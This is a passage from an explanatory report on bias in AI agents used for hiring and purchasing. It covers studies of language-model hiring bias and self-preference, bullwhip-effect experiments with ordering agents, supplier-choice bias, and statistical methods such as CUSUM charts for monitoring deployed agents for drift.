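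Gaps can be much larger when the task is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models simple hiring prompts with an instruction to avoid bias and found almost no bias. They then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An employer that tested one of these models only with a short prompt could miss bias that appears in deployment.

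The models also reacted to colleges with mostly Black students, so removing names would not have solved this. Moving the models' internal signals for race and gender to a neutral midpoint between the groups usually reduced the gap to less than one point. This requires access to the inside of the model, which employers that rent one over the internet do not normally have.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the decision. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of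 four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

A company's hiring software could therefore select slightly more women for interviews and then suggest paying them less. GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates were $899 a year higher for White men than for White women with the same record. If salaries followed those estimates and the gap never changed, a White woman would earn almost $9,000 less over ten years.

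### Models that prefer their own writing

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same models that employers use to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had language models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. The larger models' self-preference, adjusted for writing quality, was 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Models sometimes chose their own summary even when human judges thought the original was better.

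Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting four résumés out of ten. Applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The effect was strongest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut self-preference from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one reduced self-preference to 30 points or less for all three models tested.

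The effect looks much smaller when every applicant uses AI and the screening model receives the whole application. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, 11 models wrote cover letters and nine scored them from 1 to 10. The most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points when the scorer had only the letter, but the largest advantage was 0.12 when the scorer also had the CV. Strong candidates scored 2.25 points above moderate ones on their CVs alone, so the choice of writing tool mattered only in close cases. With the worst pairing of tools, that choice moved about two of 25 strong candidates below weaker ones.

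These results are compatible. Xu and colleagues compared AI writing with human writing and showed only the summary, while Pagan and colleagues compared AI tools with one another. Self-preference also varied by model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst throughout, so applicants who cannot pay for a better model may be at a disadvantage.

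Xu and colleagues suggest that the preference could grow through a feedback loop over repeated rounds of hiring, as applicants copy the winning style until it dominates. However, their simulation covers only one round.

### Recruiters with and without AI advice

Human recruiters are a poor standard of fairness. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Recruiters also read quickly, spending a median of 31 seconds on a résumé in research cited by Li and colleagues.

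Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' test had racial gaps that were smaller than those Kline and colleagues found among employers, and that ran in the opposite direction. But a model can apply the same habit at hundreds of companies, while a recruiter's habits affect only the applicants they see. A model is also easier to check than a recruiter, because a tester can change one name and rerun it as often as needed.

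Employers often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington tested this safeguard with 528 people, who chose between applicants of different races with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose all groups about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people followed it in up to 90% of cases. The applicants were invented, and recruiters with their own jobs at stake might be more careful. Still, the result suggests that a human reviewer may do little to reduce a bias that comes from the software.

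### What employers never learn about the people they reject

Software that learns from past hiring can preserve old preferences for years. In the best-known case, Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental tool on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and abandoned it after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

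New data may not correct such a preference, because there is no record of how rejected applicants would have done. Li and colleagues used the large company's records to compare two ways of choosing whom to interview. A standard program picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, while an exploring program picked those whose chance could be highest, given the uncertainty of the prediction.

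Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. The company has seen many people like the first, and the true figure probably lies between 8% and 12%. It has seen few like the second, whose true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The standard program scores them equally, while the exploring program chooses the second because the top of that range, 18%, is higher than 12%. Whatever the result, its estimates for similar people will be more precise next time.

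| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Share of those interviewed whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs found far more people the company would hire than its recruiters did. The standard program cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half. The exploring program's success rate was 5 percentage points lower than the standard program's, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees was nearly six times as large. In an extension, the exploring program was also better at detecting simulated changes in which applicants were worth hiring.

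These estimates come from old records rather than a live trial. The programs could learn only from people whom recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers had to estimate the success of the others. Success meant that the company would hire the person. If its interviewers were biased, both programs would learn that bias, and exploring at the first stage would not remove it.

### Biased throughout or getting worse?

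There is no good evidence that any live hiring system has become more biased over time, rather than being biased throughout. The pymetrics data cover four years, but the main results combine those years and do not establish a trend. The admissions program at St George's reproduced an old gap year after year without widening it. The comparison of standard and exploring programs shows why a standard program might fail to correct its errors, but it does not show that those errors grow.

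Even if the gap stays constant, wrongful exclusions add up over time. If the people wrongly excluded apply again and fail for the same reason, the harm is concentrated on fewer people.

The gap can also change suddenly when an employer updates the software. Among OpenAI's models in Gao and colleagues' test, it went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to almost nothing. An average over all three would look fairly balanced, but it wouldn't help applicants the first model had rejected. An employer can rerun the same résumés on every version to separate such changes from changes in who applies.

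### Courts and regulators

In the main American test case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports his claim that the algorithm blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him.

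In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must also face claims on behalf of Black applicants and women. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday responded on 10 November by asking the judge to break up the age group and refuse the wider class actions, which it says could include millions of people. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for a hearing on the class action. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

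Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. It adds that two different companies built the disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. The case therefore depends partly on whether thousands of employers with the same vendor are really using the same system, a question that also matters for monoculture.

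New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the law sets no minimum impact ratio.

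Few employers appear to comply with the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software.

Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

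Even with better enforcement, the audits would miss some bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from different jobs and employers, which made the pymetrics results look acceptable. An audit of one tool also cannot detect a gap that builds up over several hiring stages.

The four-fifths rule is part of federal disparate impact law, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment policy remained unclear. An executive order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring their own lawsuits. But they rarely have the records needed to calculate a selection rate, and a small gap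 shows up only in data on many people.

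## Supply chains: growing order swings and skewed choice of suppliers

A company that orders too much soon finds the goods piling up in its warehouse, so errors in ordering should be easier to correct than errors in hiring. But deliveries take time, so an agent may repeat an order before it sees the effect of the first, and its supplier may mistake the extra orders for a real rise in demand. A buyer also learns little about the suppliers it turns down, just as an employer learns little about the applicants it rejects.

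### Why orders swing more than sales

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales, and to vary more at each step away from the customer. Procter & Gamble noticed it with Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and shops' sales barely fluctuated, but distributors' orders varied much more.

In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced the effect to four causes, all of which can result from sensible decisions. A company whose sales rise may raise its forecast and order extra stock. If it saves on freight by ordering once a month, its supplier gets one large order and then nothing for weeks. Buyers who expect a shortage ask for more than they need, hoping for a larger share, and cancel when supplies recover. Temporary discounts lead buyers to stock up and then stop ordering.

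In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculated how much forecasting and delivery times contribute to growing order swings. Suppose a shop sells 100 cases a week, forecasts from the average of its last five weeks, and keeps enough stock on hand or on order to cover two weeks of forecast sales. One week it sells 110 cases. The average rises by 2 and the stock target by 4, so the shop orders 114 cases to replace the 110 it sold and meet the new target. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average. The target falls by 4, and the shop orders 96 cases after selling 100.

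If sales vary randomly and independently from week to week, this rule gives

variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where variance is the average squared distance from the mean, L is the lead time in weeks and p is the number of weeks in the average. With L = 2 and p = 5, orders have at least 2.12 times the variance of sales. If a wholesaler and a distributor follow the same rule, each using the orders it receives, the variance after three stages is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5 times that of sales. The typical swing is then about three times as large.

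If all three forecast from the shop's sales instead, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about 6.3. Sharing the sales data helps, but each company still adds its own stock adjustment. Averaging over 20 weeks would reduce the single-stage ratio to 1.22, but the shop would react slowly to a real change in demand.

In this example, each company's average order equals its average sales, so no company is biased towards ordering too much or too little. The swings in orders still cost money because they leave companies with too much stock at some times and too little at others.

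### Forgetting what is already on its way

Most experiments on the bullwhip effect use the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how many cases of beer to order or produce. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the usual version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Under one common set of rules, each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a buyer costs $1.

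In 1989 John Sterman found that players undercount the supply line, the goods they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a wholesaler is 10 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. A careful player orders 10 extra cases once. A player who looks only at current stock still sees a shortage in the second and third weeks, orders another 10 each time, and ends up with 20 too many. This is a bias because every error during the shortage leads to ordering too much.

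Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed all four operational causes of the bullwhip effect. According to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), their players knew the distribution of customer demand, prices stayed constant, and nobody had to batch orders or ration stock. The effect remained, partly because players still under-counted the supply line.

Language models make the same mistake. In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and ChatGPT models play the 20-week game 32 times under each set of conditions. They estimated how strongly an agent's order responded to goods in stock and to goods on order. A sensible player would give the two equal weight, but the agents consistently gave less to goods on order.

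A better model in one role did not necessarily help the whole chain. Giving one upstream company a stronger DeepSeek model lowered that company's costs but raised the chain's total cost. A company that tested only its own agent would have judged the upgrade a success.

### Agents against student teams

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with student teams at Georgia Tech. Each AI team used one model for all four roles. In some versions the researchers capped each agent's spending, told every agent what customers were buying that week, or did both. The table shows the average total cost of a 20-week game.

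| Model | No help | Spending cap | Customer demand shared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

The students' costs averaged 3,207, and the best AI teams' costs were 80% lower. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by the same researchers, reported savings of up to 67%.

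The student average is a weak benchmark, however, because a few teams did very badly. The median team's cost was 1,735, lower than that of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick without help. The Qwen result is more convincing because its average cost with both kinds of help was below even the best student team's 695.50.

A small test by Happily Labs (2026), a company's research group, had the opposite result. Over 36 weeks, four teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents had costs 2.6 times as high as the human teams' costs. Customers never bought more than 8 cases a week, but the agents' largest orders grew with each step away from the customer, while the human players' largest orders barely grew. The AI retailers' costs stayed between 656 and 996, but total costs for each chain were between 4,787 and 7,160.

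By these figures, the human teams spent about 2,250 over 36 weeks, less than the Georgia Tech average for 20 weeks, so either these players were much better or the rules were easier. The test had only four AI teams, so it cannot show that Opus 4.8 is generally bad at the game, but it shows that a capable model can still produce a strong bullwhip effect.

### Different orders from the same starting point

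A company needs to know what an agent's worst runs cost as well as its average run. Long and colleagues repeated a 25-week game 30 times with the same customers and instructions. GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst run. The Qwen model's averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847.

People can be even less predictable. The student average excludes one team that spent 208,920 in a 20-week game and another that spent about 79,900 in a 25-week game. Excluding them makes the average more informative but hides the worst human failures, which a comparison of reliability should include.

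Differences in orders between AI runs grew over time and along the chain from retailer to factory. By week 15, the retailer's orders were still nearly the same in every run, while the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Long and colleagues call this effect the agent bullwhip.

Their mathematical model explains how this can happen. Each company keeps enough stock to cover θ weeks of forecast orders, gives the latest order a weight of λ in its forecast, and makes a random error when it sets its target. At each step up the chain, the variance it inherits grows by a factor of at least

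Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If all four companies make errors of the same typical size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³, or about 28, times the variance of the retailer's orders, even when customer demand is constant. The model leaves out some features of the real game, such as the rule that orders cannot be negative, so the factor of 28 is only an illustration.

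Taking the most common of many answers to the same question often makes a model more reliable. Here, voting over 10 or even 100 answers did not make the orders more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable rule for managing stock, so further answers repeat the same poor reasoning. But if a model always made the same mistake, its runs would be equally bad and very similar. The models' answers must also have been split between several different orders.

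Details of how a test is implemented can also change a model's score. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a pilot study of agents in a disrupted supply chain, uses its own runs as a case study of this effect.

### Budgets, training and shared information

A spending limit is the simplest way to restrain an agent that orders too much during a shortage. When Long and colleagues limited spending to twice total customer demand in the 25-week game, the Qwen model's average cost fell by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But they knew total demand in advance, while a real company would have to estimate it. If the limit were too low, the agent couldn't order enough when demand rose.

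Training worked better. Long and colleagues trained one shared Qwen model on the experience of all four companies, then ran a separate copy in each role. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the worst run cost 1,353. When they trained a separate model for each company on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The need to pool data is a serious practical obstacle, because independent companies rarely want to show one another their costs.

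Sharing information requires less of the agents. Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders varied with and without shared information, and compared the agents with students in two earlier experiments. The table gives the median variance.

| Players | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
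| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Students, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Students, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Variance fell in every group, though the drop among the Dallas students could easily be due to chance. The models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, had steadier orders to begin with.

In Long and colleagues' experiments, more information did not always help the models. All of them did better when they knew current customer demand. Adding a five-week history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Figures on stock already on its way helped little and often made the order swings larger. Evidently, reminding an agent what is in its supply line is not enough to correct its under-counting.

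Agents can also tell each other what they plan to do. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), they told their neighbours how their orders would change if conditions changed. After customer demand doubled, orders settled within three to four rounds, compared with more than ten when the same agents exchanged ordinary messages. Total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) explores a related approach in which agents for different companies negotiate a consensus on matters such as stock levels and delivery times.

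These results are good evidence that language models can avoid the bullwhip effect. But they come from games in which everyone wants the lowest total cost, whereas real companies may have reasons to exaggerate their needs or hide a shortage.

### Companies that trade for their own profit

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) gave agents businesses to run and told them to make money. *Claude Coke*, their position paper from ETH Zurich, reports that ordinary coordination failures between the agents could push a business into loss, and that bankruptcies were common. The project covers 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. In the beer game, a company with a huge backlog accumulates costs until the last week, but a company that can go bankrupt may disappear and leave its customers without a supplier. A temporary swing in orders can therefore do permanent damage.

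*CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers that trade for 90 days, with perishable stock and sales on credit. The model under test runs one roaster and is scored on that roaster's net income, while a fixed model runs the other five companies. This setting is more realistic than the beer game, but a high score doesn't mean that the whole chain works well, since a roaster can raise its income at its suppliers' expense.

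### The first offer and the top of the page

In the beer game, every company has only one supplier. An agent that can choose between suppliers may consistently choose badly, and this bias can persist even when its orders are steady.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with those businesses' agents and make purchases. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A difference of a few seconds between software agents' replies is almost no evidence of the quality of the goods, although a human buyer might reasonably take a quick reply as a sign of good service.

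*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested how a product's position on the page affects whether AI agents choose it. Researchers built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and endorsements. The agents preferred lower prices and better ratings, as they should, but position also strongly affected their choices. Different models favoured different positions, and changing the interface did not easily remove the bias.

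Upgrading a model could also change which options it tends to choose. A supplier might then lose many of its orders overnight without having changed its product or price. The results from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to which position a model from late 2026 would tend to choose.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) builds such findings into a mathematical model of an agent's choice:

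score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

In this model, the best position on the page adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price typically change it by about 0.15. A poor product at the top will therefore usually beat a good one further down. The formula assumes this strong position bias, so the results illustrate its consequences but are not evidence that real agents have it.

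A well-known brand may have a similar advantage, because a model's training data usually contains far more about an established supplier than about a new one. The mock shop is only indirect evidence for this, since its researchers warn that endorsements can drive an agent's choice. It also sold consumer goods, whereas a manufacturer buying parts usually has technical specifications and a list of approved suppliers, which leave less room for such preferences.

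Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that buyers' mistakes are harmless to a market only if they are independent and average out to zero. If many buyers use the same model, its preference for the top of the page meets neither condition. One supplier could then run short while an equally good one had spare capacity. Fear of shortages is one cause of the bullwhip effect, so biased supplier choice might also make orders swing more, although these experiments did not test that.

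### A supplier without orders has no record

A bias towards the first offer can outlast its original cause. Suppose an agent estimates a supplier's reliability as

(on-time deliveries + 1) / (all deliveries + 2)

so that a supplier with no record starts at 50%. Supplier A always replies first and gets the first 100 orders. It delivers 90 of them on time, which gives it an estimate of 91/102, or 89%. Supplier B is on time 98% of the time, but the agent has never used it, so its estimate is still 50%.

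The owner then notices the bias and tells the agent to ignore who replied first and choose the more reliable supplier. The agent still picks A. Each new order adds to A's record and leaves B's empty, so the agent can keep passing over B indefinitely.

Trial orders would solve the problem, just as interviewing less familiar applicants did in the hiring study. B would need eight on-time deliveries in a row to reach 9/10 and overtake A. If the agent sent one order in 20 to B, this would take 160 orders in total. A company that orders daily could do this within half a year, while one that signs a single contract a year could not realistically do it.

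A buyer can also break the loop by asking B's other customers for references or inspecting its factory, and a new supplier can break it by offering a discount to win its first order. The loop is strongest when an agent relies only on its own purchase history, or when the other customers' agents have ignored B for the same reason. Tests of single purchases cannot show whether this happens with real purchasing agents, so the question is still open.

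### What is known from live use

Gieger and Metzger write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (2026) that most supply chains still depend on people to pass decisions between disconnected systems. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells business software, so has little reason to understate how far automation has gone.

Most of the documented live cases are small shops. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. At the Stockholm café, the AI mistakenly ordered too many gloves and napkins, but Anthropic reports that its own shop agent kept track of stock and reordered when supplies ran low.

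Each of these agents is a single buyer at the end of a chain, so these cases cannot show whether order swings grow from one company to the next. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the orders a company receives with the orders it places, then do the same for its suppliers.

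## Statistical monitoring of live agents

To detect a bias that builds up slowly, a company usually has to compare many of an agent's decisions with an earlier record. Whether it succeeds depends on which record it chooses, how much data it has and how often it checks.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Most checks test one decision at a time, so they can miss slow drift. Suppose a shop lets its agent set prices within 5% of the list price, and over a year the agent's prices drift from the list price to 4% below it. No sale breaks the rule, but if the shop has weekly sales of $10,000, it ends up losing about $400 a week.

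Comparing averages can also fail if the baseline moves. A shop might compare each day with the previous 30 days so that seasonal changes don't set off alarms. Suppose its agent's average discount rises each day by 0.01 standard deviations of its normal daily variation. The baseline days are on average 15.5 days earlier than the day being checked, so the measured gap stays at about 0.155 standard deviations however long the drift continues.

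| Days of drift | Gap from the previous 30 days | Gap from a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.155 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 1.00 |
| 365 | 0.155 | 3.65 |

A moving baseline also absorbs sudden changes. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves under simple assumptions that such a monitor can detect a lasting shift only until its window fills with post-shift data. After that, it raises alarms no more often than if nothing had changed. With a 30-day window, an alarm that a manager ignores for a month may stop even though nobody has fixed the problem.

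A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it also flags changes the owner wants. Helm and Priebe's team simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, while agents that updated their memories did much better. A monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly flagged the agents that were updating, while one with a moving baseline mostly did not.

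A company can run both kinds and investigate when they disagree. If it decides a change is legitimate, it can approve a new baseline but should keep the original for comparison. Otherwise it can miss the drift that builds up across approvals, since ten acceptable changes of 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction add up to 3 standard deviations.

Rerunning saved cases avoids seasonal effects because the inputs never change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends doing this after every update. It measures the share of saved requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This share misses changes within an outcome, such as approving a $40 refund instead of a $20 one, so *RADE* also recommends separately scoring whether the answers are correct.

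Comparing each version only with the previous one also lets the baseline move. If each of 20 updates turns a different 1% of the first version's refusals into approvals, no comparison shows a change of more than 1%, but the last version approves 20% of the requests that the first one refused. The owner should also compare each version with the first approved version.

### Adding up small deviations

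The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting shifts by adding them up. E. S. Page published the method in 1954. The chart converts each observation into y, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations, and updates a running sum:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + y − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum C passes a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k from each new value y keeps ordinary variation from building up, and resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative prevents a long run of low values from hiding a later rise. A second sum, with −y in place of y, detects falls.

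*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The average rises after the seventh observation, when C is 0.14. The next five values of y are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43, which take C to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. The alarm comes on the fifth of these observations, when C passes h. A chart that checks only whether a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the average raises no alarm at any point in the example.

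The chapter also gives the average number of observations before an alarm. In the first row nothing has changed, so every alarm is false.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM finds a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the plain chart, with fewer false alarms. The plain chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so people often run both. The CUSUM has its own international standard, which, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, includes decision rules and ways to calculate these averages.

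In the example of the slowly rising discount, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would start to rise after day 50, when the gap exceeds the allowance of 0.5. It would raise an alarm on day 82 without random variation, and usually earlier with it. With the 30-day baseline, the gap of 0.155 never reaches the allowance, so the sum has no tendency to grow. Helm and Priebe's team also make the point that, for lasting shifts, a CUSUM can't correct for a moving baseline.

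The choice of observation also matters. A shop that makes 465 sales a day and charts each sale separately would get about one false alarm a day. Charting daily averages works better because averaging reduces random variation. If an agent undercharges by 0.1% and individual sales have a standard deviation of 2%, the bias is a twentieth of a standard deviation on each sale. The average of 400 independent sales has a standard deviation of 0.1%, so the same bias is one standard deviation on a chart of daily averages. A shop with 400 sales a day would catch it in about ten days, after losing about $40 if each item sells for $10.

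These figures assume independent observations and an accurate baseline. Sales on neighbouring days are often similar, which makes false alarms more frequent, so an owner should test the settings on past data first.

### Gaps between groups

Detecting a small gap between groups takes a lot of data. Suppose an employer tests for a difference between selection rates p₁ and p₂ at 5% significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of applicants it needs in each group is about

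n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² and comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

| Selection rates | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

Halving the gap between two groups' selection rates roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to detect it. Selection rates of 50% and 40% are at the limit of the four-fifths rule, and many employers could detect that gap within a year. But an employer that gets 200 applicants a month from each group would need about four years to detect a gap between 50% and 48%. Even if one group is far larger, detecting this smaller gap still requires about 4,900 applicants from the smaller group. Until an employer has enough applicants, a result that is not statistically significant is poor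 evidence of fairness.

A CUSUM chart can track a gap over time, but its threshold may not suit every population. *KAISEN* (2026) tested these charts on medical risk models, including 48 runs in which researchers changed the gap between patient groups. At a threshold of 6 standard deviations, the charts missed eight changes, seven in one cohort, while all 27 false alarms came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold and advises setting one from data on the population where the model is used, then resetting it when that population changes.

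### Repeated looks and many subgroups

When nothing is wrong, a test at 5% significance still has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. An employer that runs one on new data every month therefore has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A standard test compared recent grades with a baseline after every new observation. When nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams about chatbot answers and 67% of those about text summaries. When the chatbot data did change, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams, so it can seem to detect problems faster than it does.

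One solution is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that something has changed, at odds that would be fair if nothing had. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's balance ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often it is checked. An alarm set at $20 therefore has the same limit on its chance of ever being false, whereas a CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Li's version of this method gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. On the chatbot data, it detected 97% of changes, with a typical delay of 120 to 498 items depending on the change.

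Checking many subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. Testing 20 independent subgroups at the 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. But at this stricter level, telling a rate of 50% from one of 48% requires about 18,700 applicants per group.

A monitor that pools all subgroups needs less data but can miss a problem confined to one of them. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, a pooled monitor never detected it, but separate monitors for each topic did. An agent's owner may do best to choose in advance a few subgroups to monitor separately, based on where a bias would do the most harm.

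Some popular detectors also give false alarms because they have too little data. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census records whose distribution never changed. One detector, the population stability index, compares how many records fall into each of ten ranges. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples differ, raised an alarm on less than one day in 30 at every sample size. Singh also credits the Bonferroni correction with a substantial drop in false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it.

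### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor can only chart outcomes the owner already knows about. The owner of a hiring agent may wait a year to learn how well a new employee works out, and a shop may get complaints weeks after a sale. Recent decisions then look better than they are, because some problems have not been reported yet. A shop can avoid this by counting only complaints made within a fixed period after each sale, such as 30 days, and leaving out sales more recent than that.

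When outcomes are scarce, people can check a random sample and a cheaper AI judge can grade everything. Suppose the judge marks 4% of 10,000 refunds as mistakes. People check a random 200 of the 10,000 and find mistakes in 7%, while the judge had marked 5% of those 200. The judge's figure is about 2 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all the refunds is 6%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on a question-answering model. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method without this correction, and kept false alarms below its target of 15%. The AI judge seems to have shortened the delay, but only from about 250 steps to about 220.

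The judge's provider may also update it, which can lower the agent's grades even though the agent is the same. To detect such updates, Li had the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. A change in the agent cannot affect those answers, so if their grades change, the judge has changed.

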